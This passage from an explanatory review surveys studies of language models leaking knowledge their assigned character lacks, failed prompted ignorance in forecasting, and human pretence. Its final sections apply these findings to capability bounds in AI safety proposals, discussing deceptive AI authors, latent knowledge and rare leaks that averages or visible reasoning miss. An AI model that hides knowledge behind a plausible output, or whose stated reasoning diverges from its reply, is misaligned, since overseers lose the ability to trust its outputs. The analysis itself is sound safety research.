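Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. A model could avoid leakage by having its character claim to know nothing. Zhang therefore included scenes in which the character could hear and understand the speech, and measured how often the replies used it. The table shows net use in points and this permitted use as a percentage of replies.

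| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked facts the character could not know, and all six used nearly everything the character was allowed to know. The proprietary models answered only the question about what was said, which caused the most leakage in the open-weight models. On that question, the 11 smaller models averaged 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech, so comparing the proprietary models with the smaller models' overall averages understates the difference between the two groups.

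Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use was 26.0 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but 35.8 when the prompt explicitly marked the speech as not understood. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the increase may be due to chance, but the explicit mark clearly didn't have the large benefit one would expect.

### The same secret in a different layout

One open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 51 points for unheard speech in the main experiment but almost nothing in the later scenes. Both sets of prompts marked the speech as inaudible. To find out what made the difference, Zhang replaced parts of the later prompts (the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the companion's question) with the equivalent parts from the main experiment.

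Changing only the layout raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. Changing only the character description had almost no effect on Gemma but raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68. When Zhang repeated both changes on 96 new scenes, the scores rose from 0 to 96 and from 6 to 72, respectively. In at least 80% of replies, both models still used speech that the character could hear, so the changes mainly affected whether they respected the limit on what the character could know.

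With all four parts replaced by those from the main experiment, Gemma reached 100 points, about twice its score in that experiment. The effect therefore also depends on how the parts interact with the rest of the prompt.

Two proprietary models were also sensitive to the format. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when all four parts were replaced, although neither the new layout nor the new character description had any effect by itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0.5 to 13. The other four stayed at or below 1 point.

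A model that keeps a secret perfectly in one format may therefore reveal it in another. If Zhang had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only on the later prompts, it would have looked as reliable as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol might also fail in a format that Zhang didn't try, but it succeeded under the same changes that made the other models fail.

### Facts that are not in the prompt

Zhang could stop the leakage by leaving the hidden fact out of the prompt, but that doesn't work for facts a model learned in training. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 characters, half of them fictional, and asked the models about things from outside each character's time or world. Some questions were about whether the character knew of the thing. Others were multiple-choice questions about the thing itself, and the correct choice was an option such as "I cannot answer that question."

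Gemini 3.5 Flash recognized the limits of the character's knowledge 94.0% of the time but declined to answer only 64.4% of the factual questions. The figures were 86.9% and 45.2% for GPT-5.5, and 91.3% and 18.9% for the older GPT-4o. As in Zhang's experiment, the models were much better at stating these limits than at keeping to them. Multiple-choice questions may make declining harder because they present the answer alongside the option to decline.

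A model that doesn't decline may be guessing rather than leaking what it knows. For questions about people or things from outside the character's world, the researchers took the cases where a model had recognized the limit but still chosen the factually correct option. They then tested whether it could answer a related question when the character should know the answer. GPT-5.5 could in 510 of 519 cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388. GPT-4o produced only 60 such cases, even though it declined far less often. Many of its failures seem to have been wrong answers, which break the character's limits without giving away a fact.

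### Telling a model what year it is

Another test is whether a model can set aside everything it learned after a given date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt could simulate an earlier knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data stops. They told models that their memory ended on December 31 of a given year and that they must assume they had never learned anything later. This is prompted ignorance, in which a model has to answer as if it had never learned certain facts.

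The researchers wrote 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who is president of the United States. Another 303 were about the meanings of words. For example, a model with a cutoff around 2010 should define "TikTok" as a ticking sound, not a video app. The remaining 689 were about the consequences of later events. In 2018, a person would have said that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because nobody knew that a pandemic would delay the games until 2021.

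GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B averaged about 82.5% success on changed facts and 70.0% on word meanings, but only 19.2% on consequences. The researchers also tested two models that reason before they answer. The table shows success rates for four of the five models, as a range where the two versions of the prompt gave different results.

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
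|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 69–75% | 14–20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 57–58% | 13–15% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89–90% | 57–62% | 48–53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84–85% | 67% | 70–72% |

A model can answer the question about the president by recalling who held office in the given year. The question about the Olympics doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the date it recalls depends on something that hasn't happened yet. This probably explains why reasoning helped a lot with consequences but little with changed facts.

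The success rates are hard to interpret, though. For facts and consequences, the models chose between a modern answer and a period one, and succeeded if the prompt made them switch. A model that chose at random when given the prompt would switch about half the time, so o3's result on consequences is no better than chance. GPT-4o's much lower rate means it usually kept the modern answer.

The test of word meanings was lenient in another way, because it passed any definition that was even slightly closer to the old meaning than the model's original definition. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. One item assumes that a person in 2021 would have predicted gradual growth in Nvidia's share price, but a real investor might have predicted something else.

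### Forecasting the past

If prompted ignorance worked, people who test models as forecasters could ask about events that are already over instead of waiting years for results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether it works, using nine models and yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They give the number of questions as 470 in one place and 477 in another. The larger figure matches the total of their two groups, 201 questions settled before every model's knowledge cutoff and 276 settled after all the cutoffs.

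Every model could have learned the outcomes of the older questions in training, but not those of the newer ones. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models could set aside everything later, they should have done about equally well on both groups of questions.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores 0.01, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

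The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It worked well for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap and left a difference of 0.010. For politics and geopolitics, it closed 33% and left a difference of 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because these events appear so often in the training data.

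Asking the models to reason step by step under the instruction made little difference. The reasoning appeared to follow the instruction, since about 98% to 99% of it made no explicit reference to later events. But the three models with special training in reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.086 compared with 0.064 when answering directly).

One of the examples shows why checking the reasoning isn't enough. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that wars like this rarely end within a year and suggested a starting estimate of 10% to 20%. It then gave a probability of 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have lowered the estimate in the same way, so only a pattern across many questions can reveal the leakage.

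In other cases the leakage was obvious. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that one certainly would, and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the new member's accession. They hadn't done so by the date in the prompt.

The newer questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. They compare this small difference with average model scores of 0.11 and 0.24. They label the 0.11 as a score with the instruction, but it is probably the score without it, because the resulting gap of 0.13 is almost twice the gap they report elsewhere with the instruction. The gap with the instruction would then be about 0.07, which is still several times the human one.

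However, the human forecasts don't rule out another explanation, that the newer questions required the model to forecast further ahead. The instruction gave the same date for every question, but the older questions were settled by about April 2024 and the newer ones only after January 2025. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have had to forecast at most about 15 months ahead for the older questions and more than two years ahead for the newer ones, so it would probably have done worse on the newer ones even without leakage. The human forecasters didn't have this problem, because they made their predictions soon after each question opened and could read the latest news.

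Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, raise a more general problem with comparing scores before and after a cutoff. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, and this knowledge goes out of date. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have learned any of the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, a difference that would have looked like leakage in a simple comparison.

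Zhang and Stadie argue that a sudden jump at the cutoff is better evidence, because legitimate knowledge fades gradually, while a model can't have learned outcomes from after that date. Li and colleagues report such jumps for two models under the instruction. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 around its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 around its January 2025 cutoff. On questions from the last three months of 2024, which only DeepSeek could have learned about, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have learned about.

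These comparisons are strong evidence that the models used outcomes they were told to ignore. They don't show how much of the remaining 52% came from leakage, because the longer forecasting period may account for some of it.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, such instructions fail partly because models can't reliably tell when their own knowledge dates from. So a model that keeps to a character's limits when the prompt states them explicitly could still mistakenly use facts from after a cutoff date.

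The surest solution is to use a model that never learned the facts. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, each trained from scratch on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. Tests confirmed that each model's knowledge stopped at its cutoff. But the models have only 1.3 billion parameters each, far fewer than the models in these experiments, so they are much less capable.

### How well people pretend not to know

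People aren't perfect at setting aside what they know either. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, had 1,001 adults play games whose solutions they already knew. About half played Battleship, in which the player searches a grid of 25 squares for three hidden ships. The rest played Hangman, in which the player guesses a word letter by letter.

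Each person played five normal games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen and they had to play as if they couldn't see it. They earned a bonus for playing like someone without the solution, so finding the ships quickly was no advantage.

Most players were good at pretending not to know the answers. Twenty of the 500 Battleship players gave themselves away by finding every ship without a miss. The others needed an average of 16.1 guesses when pretending and 15.9 when playing normally. In Hangman, pretenders made about one more wrong guess per game than real players did (2.80 compared with 1.94). They also made more wrong guesses on words that real players found harder, with a correlation of 0.97 across words.

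Even the pretenders' wrong guesses made sense, given what they were pretending not to know. After hitting the second square of a two-square ship, real Battleship players checked whether it was the three-square ship 52% of the time if they hadn't found that ship yet, and 4% of the time if they had. Pretenders knew which ship they had hit, but they made the same check 22% and 4% of the time.

Pretenders also copied the timing of real players, who guessed faster when they were about to score a hit and paused longer after one. In Battleship they exaggerated the difference in speed, guessing about 0.3 seconds faster on hits than on misses, compared with 0.1 seconds in real games.

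The pretenders' games were also too similar to each other. The number of misses varied much less from game to game than it does in real play. Hangman pretenders tended to start with the same letter whatever the word, and relied more on common letters such as E and T. Mazor and colleagues argue that people acted out a simplified idea of how they would play without the solution, rather than managing to forget it. If people had played normally except for some influence from the solution, their games should have become more varied, because each solution would have affected the guesses differently.

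The clearest effect of knowing the answer came from a half-finished Hangman game. The word was a fruit, and the player saw _A_A_A. Among real players, 90% guessed B or N, presumably thinking of BANANA. Pretenders who knew that the answer was BANANA did so 78% of the time, but only 29% did when they knew that it was PAPAYA, although the visible letters were the same. Many of them avoided P because they realized it would look suspiciously good, but they didn't foresee that a real player would have thought of BANANA first.

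In this case, knowing the answer made people avoid it, whereas the forecasting models' predictions moved towards the outcomes they were supposed to ignore. The tasks are too different to directly compare how well people and models pretend, since the players imagined themselves without a fact, while Zhang's models spoke for someone else. Mazor and colleagues also didn't test any models.

In both cases, however, the pretence was hard to detect from one example. The players later watched recordings of other people's games and tried to tell which were pretend. They were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. A simple program that used three measures, including the player's typical speed and how sensible the guesses were, was right 72% of the time in Battleship and 60% in Hangman.

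## Why does knowledge come through, and do stronger models hold it back better?

Some of the earliest experiments of this kind produced simulated people who knew too much. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had OpenAI's models re-enact four classic studies. In one, 1,500 simulated people, who differed only in title and surname, each answered ten general-knowledge questions with a number. The prompt said that they couldn't look anything up and should guess if they weren't sure.

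The table shows four questions that real people had also answered in an earlier study. It gives the median answer, followed by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers). OpenAI's davinci is a base model, and text-davinci-003 is a later version trained to follow instructions.

| Question | Correct answer | Real people | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
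| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100°C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

On all ten questions, at least half of the people simulated by text-davinci-003 gave exactly the right answer. Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion. Milička and colleagues later mistakenly said it came from another of the four experiments, the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. That game has no correct answer, and the best model's simulated players accepted and refused offers much as real people do.

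Aher and colleagues suspected that training models to be truthful and helpful caused the distortion. The distortion grew across four successive versions of davinci, which is consistent with their suspicion, but OpenAI hadn't published how it trained them. The experiment also lacked a no-persona baseline, so davinci's wide spread of answers could come from imitating people's ignorance or from gaps in the model's knowledge.

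The problem may be better described as uniformity than as accuracy, since the newer models gave nearly every simulated person the same answer, whether or not it was exactly right. At least half of the people simulated by text-davinci-002 said a dog has 38 chromosomes, when the right number is 78. GPT-4 rounded the speed of light to 300,000,000 meters per second for almost everyone. The researchers used a temperature of 1, so the uniformity came from the models putting most of their probability on one answer, not from the sampling.

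### What training as an assistant changes

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open base models with further-trained versions of the same models. Each model had to write a person's next message in real conversations from Reddit, AI chat logs, and dialogues about travel plans and bookings.

The base models wrote more like people. On a scale where 1 means two collections of text are indistinguishable, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the chat logs, and their instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. The instruction-tuned models also assigned much lower probabilities to human messages than to their own, while the base models assigned similar probabilities to both.

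The advantage was less consistent in the booking dialogues, where Kang and colleagues compared how often people and models greeted, asked or informed. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched people better than its base version did (divergence of 0.119 versus 0.175). Prompts may account for some of the differences, since the base models continued a plain transcript, while the instruction-tuned models were told to continue as the user.

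The travel dialogues come closest to showing leakage. Each simulated traveler had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the real person and the base model just replied that they were fine, while the instruction-tuned model replied that it was good and went straight on to COVID and outdoor seating. Messages from instruction-tuned models contained 2.8 to 6.6 wishes on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The instruction-tuned models tended to repeat the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to count, so the true difference may be smaller. The travelers were allowed to know their own wishes, but the instruction-tuned models brought them up where a person wouldn't.

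None of this tests whether a simulated person gets questions wrong. Kang and colleagues write that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" things. They add that base models make many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do, but they give no figures. Their evidence suggests that assistant training makes simulated people more uniform and more forthcoming, but it doesn't show that a base model would make a more believable weak student. Assistant training also doesn't prevent a model from holding back knowledge, since the proprietary models that kept their characters' secrets in Zhang's scenes are assistants too.

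### What the training text leaves out

A model can't reproduce a person's typical errors unless it has learned what they are. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) tested what a model has to see to pick up a misconception. Models didn't pick one up from wrong answers without intermediate steps, no matter how many examples they saw. If a pupil writes that 52 − 38 = 26, the answer might be a slip, but her working could show that she always takes the smaller digit from the larger one.

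Models that learned to answer like a student with a misconception applied the misconception too widely and got worse at solving problems correctly. Mixing correct examples into the training reduced this side effect. The experiment shows what kind of text a model needs, but it doesn't measure how common that text is in base models' training data.

Kang and colleagues make an argument about personality that also suggests why a weak student's style should be easier to learn than their mistakes. Word choice varies with age and education, and any large collection of text contains plenty of evidence of how. A link between two things about the same person, such as how they write and how they describe themselves, appears only in text that includes both. A model can learn a ten-year-old's vocabulary from almost anything ten-year-olds write, but to learn which reading questions they miss, it needs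 text that gives both their age and their answers. This would help explain why the language of Milička's simulated children followed age more consistently than their accuracy did.

However, missing examples can't explain why Mira Sen repeats a sentence she couldn't hear, because the prompt contains everything the model needs to avoid that mistake.

### Writing from the whole scene

Zhang suggests that models learned this habit from fiction. Stories often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things the characters failed to notice, so models learn to continue a scene using information the characters don't have. If they do this even when playing a role, they should leak about as much of that information when speaking as a character as when writing the character's lines as the scene's author.

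It did. When answering as the author what others had said, the 11 open-weight models averaged 76 points of net use for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, only 6 points less than as the character. But a model that answers every question with whatever the prompt contains would produce the same result without having learned anything from fiction. Human authors also know the whole plot, yet they usually keep it from their characters.

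A second experiment tested working out the character's limit separately from keeping to it. The model first listed only what the character could perceive and understand, then answered from its list. Listing first lowered net use by an average of 64.7%. Four models left the hidden information out of their lists and then leaked almost none of it, so they could evidently keep to the limit once they had written it down. GLM-4.7-Flash, however, included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. Net use fell to zero when Zhang replaced the hidden events with what the character could still observe.

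Models have similar trouble imitating a poor memory. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, ran classic memory experiments on people and models, and the models remembered more even when the prompt told them to imitate people. A person who reads a list of words soon forgets some of them, but the list stays in the model's prompt. Better prompts and a compactor, a tool that condenses what the model has read, made the models' forgetting more like that of people.

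### Holding on to a false belief

A pupil with a misconception is harder to imitate than Mira, who only has to say that she didn't hear. The model has to work out which wrong answer follows from a belief it doesn't share. The models in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* were much worse at this than at solving the problems, but the skill is at least partly trainable. After training on examples of mistakes, the small model Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo or better.

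Some stronger models can reason from a false belief but don't keep it for long. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), several of them wrote explanations that closely matched the misconception they were simulating. The researchers then gave the simulated students feedback. Feedback that addresses a real pupil's misconception should be more likely to change her mind than feedback that doesn't. The simulated students reacted almost identically to both kinds, dropping the belief and solving the problem again with the model's own knowledge.

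The reasoning version of one Qwen3 model changed its answers more often than the ordinary version, but the content of the feedback affected it even less. The models that wrote good explanations evidently understood the misconception, so a lack of understanding can't be the whole problem. The researchers suggest that a single prompt may not be enough to make a model stick to a belief. Senthil Kumar's simulated students similarly stopped making their errors when a later prompt asked only for a change of style.

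### Do stronger models leak less?

Balog and Bakken write of a "penalty of model capability" because the fifth-graders simulated by more capable models scored even further above real ones. But GPT-5.4 scored only 1.6 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, and without a no-persona baseline, this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 followed the role less closely. Even if the role had no effect on either model, the one that is better at reading would still score higher.

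In Zhang's scenes, leakage of foreign speech also rose with size among small models. Net use rose from 13.9 points for Qwen3.5 0.8B to 82.7 for Qwen3.5 9B, and from 12.8 for Gemma 4 E2B to 69.7 for Gemma 4 12B. But a model can reveal a Spanish secret only if it can translate the sentence and reply sensibly, so the smallest models may have leaked little because they had trouble understanding the Spanish.

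The largest Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, leaked less (45.7 points) than the 12-billion version. Its net use fell to 3.1 when a field in the scene data stated directly that the character hadn't understood. These results would make sense if models, as they get stronger, become able to use a hidden fact before they become able to hold it back.

But size alone doesn't produce that restraint, since the large DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked about as much as the small models. Differences in training seem more likely to explain the proprietary models' success, which Zhang takes as a sign that models can learn to respect such limits. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* similarly suggests that the models' training as assistants may never have included prompts that set an earlier knowledge cutoff.

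More reasoning helped one proprietary model. Zhang ran all six at the lowest reasoning setting available, then reran Claude Sonnet 5.5 at high effort. Its net use for foreign speech fell from 26.0 points to 3.0, and it still used everything its character could understand. Zhang didn't repeat this with the other five, which had little room to improve.

Turning reasoning on hardly changed most open-weight models. Across seven of them, it raised average net use for foreign speech by 0.8 points, which could be chance, and lowered it for unheard speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that reduction came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 points to 18. With reasoning on, Qwen also used what its character could hear in every reply, up from 61%, so it wasn't just withholding more information in general. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, rising from 63 to 89 points for foreign speech. In one case, it wrote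 in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand," then told the companion where the wallet was in its reply.

Reasoning also had mixed effects on how well models held back facts from training. It helped them work out the consequences of an earlier cutoff date, but Li and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse than other models at ignoring outcomes they had learned. Reasoning lets a model check its reply against a limit, but it also gives the model more opportunity to use what it has learned.

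### Leaving a blank or making a mistake

The results on model strength might conflict partly because withholding a fact and lacking a skill are different tasks. Zhang's prompts identify what the character can't know, and the model can succeed by having her say she didn't catch it. A model simulating a fifth-grader has to decide for itself which questions he would miss and choose a wrong answer to each of them.

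Gemini 3.1 Pro took both kinds of test. It leaked little knowledge in Zhang's main scenes, but when Shen and colleagues told it only what age to be, its scores as a seven-year-old and as a sixteen-year-old were almost the same. This fits the distinction, but the evidence comes from only one model, and the two tests differed in many other ways.

Two anecdotes about GPT-4 suggest that stating a character's limits in the prompt matters. When Milička and colleagues told it to play a father who had no calculator, it behaved as though it couldn't work out a precise answer. Aher and colleagues left it to infer the limits from the character's age. They asked for a story about Alice, who is five and wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. In the story, she counts on her fingers and toes, divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, and correctly gets about 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

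The data don't support a simple division between facts and skills, though. Not understanding Spanish is a missing skill, and Zhang's open-weight models followed that limit more closely than a character's failure to hear. When the prompts stated both limits in the same way, net use was 27.1 points higher for unheard speech than for Spanish. A model can apparently imitate a missing skill fairly well when the character only has to admit that she doesn't understand.

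Two other differences may matter more. One is whether the prompt states what the character doesn't know. In Zhang's tests, open-weight models leaked 18 to 33 points less when a field stated directly that the character hadn't heard, understood or seen something than when a list showed who had perceived each event. For private messages, the difference was only 3.4 points. Kang and colleagues are exploring a way to specify such limits for ordinary knowledge, but they haven't reported results. A second model would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact or method, and would let the simulated person use it only that often.

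The other difference is whether the character must simply not know something or must make a specific mistake. There is less evidence that this matters, because none of these experiments compared the two with the same models and material. A test could use two versions of Mira's scene, one in which she doesn't hear where the glove is and one in which she mishears "church" as "porch" and has to act on it. If a strong model kept her unaware of the location in the first version but sent her to the church in the second, the difficulty would lie in acting on a false belief. If it handled both, unmarked limits would be the more likely reason simulated fifth-graders do so well.

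## Does playing a weaker agent limit what the system can do?

A simulated pupil who knows too much is a nuisance to a test designer, but the same failure would weaken the main protection in some AI safety proposals. These proposals rely on a capability bound, a limit on what a system's output can achieve. Having the system simulate someone with limited abilities is supposed to create this bound. That person is usually a human expert, who becomes a weaker agent once the model is better than any expert.

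In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out one such proposal in detail. They imagine a very capable language model that people want to use for hard tasks, such as AI safety research, without knowing how it works inside. Their basic idea is to have it predict the most useful things that humans would write, and never the output of another AI.

### Predicting a human author

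The paper compares a model's training text to the view from a camera. The camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into training data. Conditioning the model means giving it an observation, usually as a prompt, and having it predict what else the camera would show.

For example, the researchers gave an early OpenAI model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem." The model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, which is probably what a person would write under that heading. When the researchers added that the page was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution.

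Playing a weaker agent limits a model's output only if the model is a predictor, rather than an agent that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal. The prompt must also make a human the most likely author, and the predicted text must stay within what that human could have written. Even then, the limit is useful only if people need work that a human could do.

Leakage could push a text beyond human level even when the model predicts a human author. A model could correctly predict that a human wrote a report and still include information that only the model has, just as Zhang's models had Mira Sen repeat a sentence she couldn't hear.

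Hubinger and colleagues worry more that the predicted author may not be human. They point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 must have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, the better the work requested in a prompt, the more likely a good predictor is to attribute it to an AI, possibly a deceptive one.

Suppose the model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and could fake any evidence. If the prompt describes a breakthrough that humans had only a 1 in a million chance of making, the breakthrough is about a hundred times more likely to be fake than real.

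The paper claims that asking a predictor for more than humans could do is unsafe, because the model would then predict an AI. It doesn't claim that a predictor can't exceed human ability. The ceiling, which the researchers call "max human", is whatever a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Even a model that never exceeded this ceiling could do far more than any one expert.

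### Would a simulated expert hold a model back?

Milička and colleagues end their article with the related claim that a model simulating a human expert won't outdo humans, however much it knows, because it will copy their imperfections too. They present this partly as a risk, since people who ask future models to be human might not get the most out of them.

Another reason to expect some loss is that models might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons step by step and so has to break a problem into parts. The parts that are easiest for a person may not be the easiest for the model, so it may do worse than it could if it divides the work as a human would.

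That is a loss of efficiency, though, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within what a human expert knows. The article's evidence comes from models playing children aged one to six, and GPT-4 often answered correctly even when playing a one-year-old. The small pilot with AI-generated portraits is more relevant, because its paper reports that leading models now outperform young adults at the task. Telling models to judge as a typical person in their twenties barely changed their accuracy. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model that outperforms people at a task may still do so when it imitates one of them.

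### An assistant in a role is not a pure predictor

A defender of the proposal can reply that most of these experiments didn't test it, because they told an assistant to play a part. The proposal instead gives a predictor evidence about the world, such as a date, a web address or the opening of a document, from which it has to infer who wrote the document.

Hubinger and colleagues say that training a model as an assistant could have either of two effects. The model might remain a predictor that always predicts one kind of text, in which case their methods still apply. Or it might stop being a predictor, and then none of their safety measures would work. They don't know which happens. If the model does stop being a predictor, a chatbot's failure to imitate a ten-year-old shows little about what a pure predictor would do.

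Kang and colleagues give the defence some mathematical support. They describe the distribution of human messages u in a context c as a mixture over possible speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here z stands for everything about the speaker that affects the message, including beliefs and goals. The context makes some speakers more likely than others, and a perfect predictor would write as one of them. If the context pointed clearly to ten-year-olds, the predictor would make ten-year-olds' mistakes about as often as they do. Kang and colleagues argue that training a model as an assistant largely breaks this link between context and speaker by giving the model one consistent personality. Their experiments support this for how people write, but not for the mistakes they make.

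Some of the experiments came closer to the proposal. Milička's prompts included transcripts of children's speech, which are evidence about a speaker rather than a description of one, but the models that continued the transcripts were trained as assistants.

The chess models are better examples of pure predictors, since they learned only from records of games. But at a low temperature, such a model could outplay everyone whose games it learned from, so even a faithful predictor can outperform the people it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues used the lowest temperature, zero, in their example about the alignment problem.

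So the defence is reasonable, but it mainly shows that the proposal lacks a good test. A good test would need a strong base model, evidence that clearly identifies a human author, and questions that the model can answer but the author couldn't.

### Why an average is not a bound

A low average score doesn't show that playing a weaker agent limits what the system can do, because a limit has to hold for every reply. Suppose a simulated novice should get 20% of a set of questions right, but in 1% of replies the model uses its own knowledge and answers correctly. The expected score rises only to 20.8%, which most experiments couldn't distinguish from 20%.

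If leaks are independent and each reply has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 replies, it is over 99%.

Hubinger and colleagues make the same argument about the chance that a run of their predictor imitates a deceptive AI. This matters because one of their safety measures requires many runs. A year's worth of research is more believable if it takes a year than if it appears overnight, so they consider splitting a project into small parts and predicting a short period of work on each. They can't feed the results of one run into the next, because that would make the combined work less believable again. If each run independently has probability p of going wrong, they can expect only about 1/p runs before one does.

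Even a perfect test result doesn't rule out rare leaks. In Zhang's test of unheard speech, GPT-6 Sol apparently didn't leak once in 576 replies. If the replies were independent, a model that leaks in 0.5% of replies would have about a 6% chance of getting the same result. That model would almost certainly leak at least once in the next thousand replies. The scenes also shared templates, so the test provides less evidence than 576 independent replies would.

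Assuming that runs fail independently is pessimistic because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the risk doesn't grow with the number of runs if they all go wrong for the same reason. For example, there might be a 1% chance that a certain prompt layout makes a model leak every time, and a 99% chance that it never does. A hundred replies in that layout would then carry the same 1% risk as one. Zhang's results suggest that layout can matter this much, but a fixed layout protects only against accidental leaks, because someone who wants the hidden knowledge can keep changing the prompt.

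The researchers also consider taking the majority answer from several runs. If each of three independent runs has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. But voting helps only if the outvoted answer does no harm by itself, so it wouldn't help if a person read all three answers.

A limit on each reply also wouldn't necessarily limit a system that produces many replies and chooses among them. If a simulated student solves a hard problem 5% of the time, twenty independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 64% of the time, and a program that can recognize a correct solution could pick it out. Kang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, called a tandem model, in which a base model writes several messages as a person and an assistant model selects one without changing it. Their assistant is meant to keep the conversation on track,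 but one that selected for correctness would make the simulated person more capable.

### Is the knowledge absent or only unspoken?

A persona prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so the model could still use all of that knowledge under a different prompt. The proposal assumes this. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a model predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to take a diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is an image of the diamond. The model may represent the theft internally, but its output doesn't show it. Researchers call this hidden information latent knowledge, and the paper's aim is to find safe uses for a predictor that don't require reading that knowledge.

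It is harder to find out whether a model works out the right answer while it is giving a wrong one. Zhang asked the open-weight models to describe the same scenes as a narrator, and they stated the hidden facts even more than when they answered as the character, at 95 points of net use for foreign speech and 97 for unheard speech. The facts were therefore at least available to the models. But these were separate replies to different requests, and Zhang didn't examine the models' internal activity.

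Karvonen's chess experiment changed the model's internal activity associated with skill, and the model then won more often. The model had only learned to continue records of games, including those of weak players. Nobody had told it to play badly or trained it to make deliberate errors. The result shows that the model could play better than it had been playing, but not that it had already found the better move each time it played a worse one.

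A more direct test would use a probe, a small program trained to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. If the probe still found the right answer while the model, playing a struggling student, gave a wrong one, the role would have changed the answer the model gave more than the one it computed internally. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the answer might be in activity the probe didn't read.

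How the researchers got the model to make errors would also matter. A prompt leaves the model's knowledge in place, whereas training it to answer wrongly could damage that knowledge or change how the model stores it. A successful probe on a model trained to make errors would therefore be only indirect evidence about persona prompts.

### Limiting what the model can read

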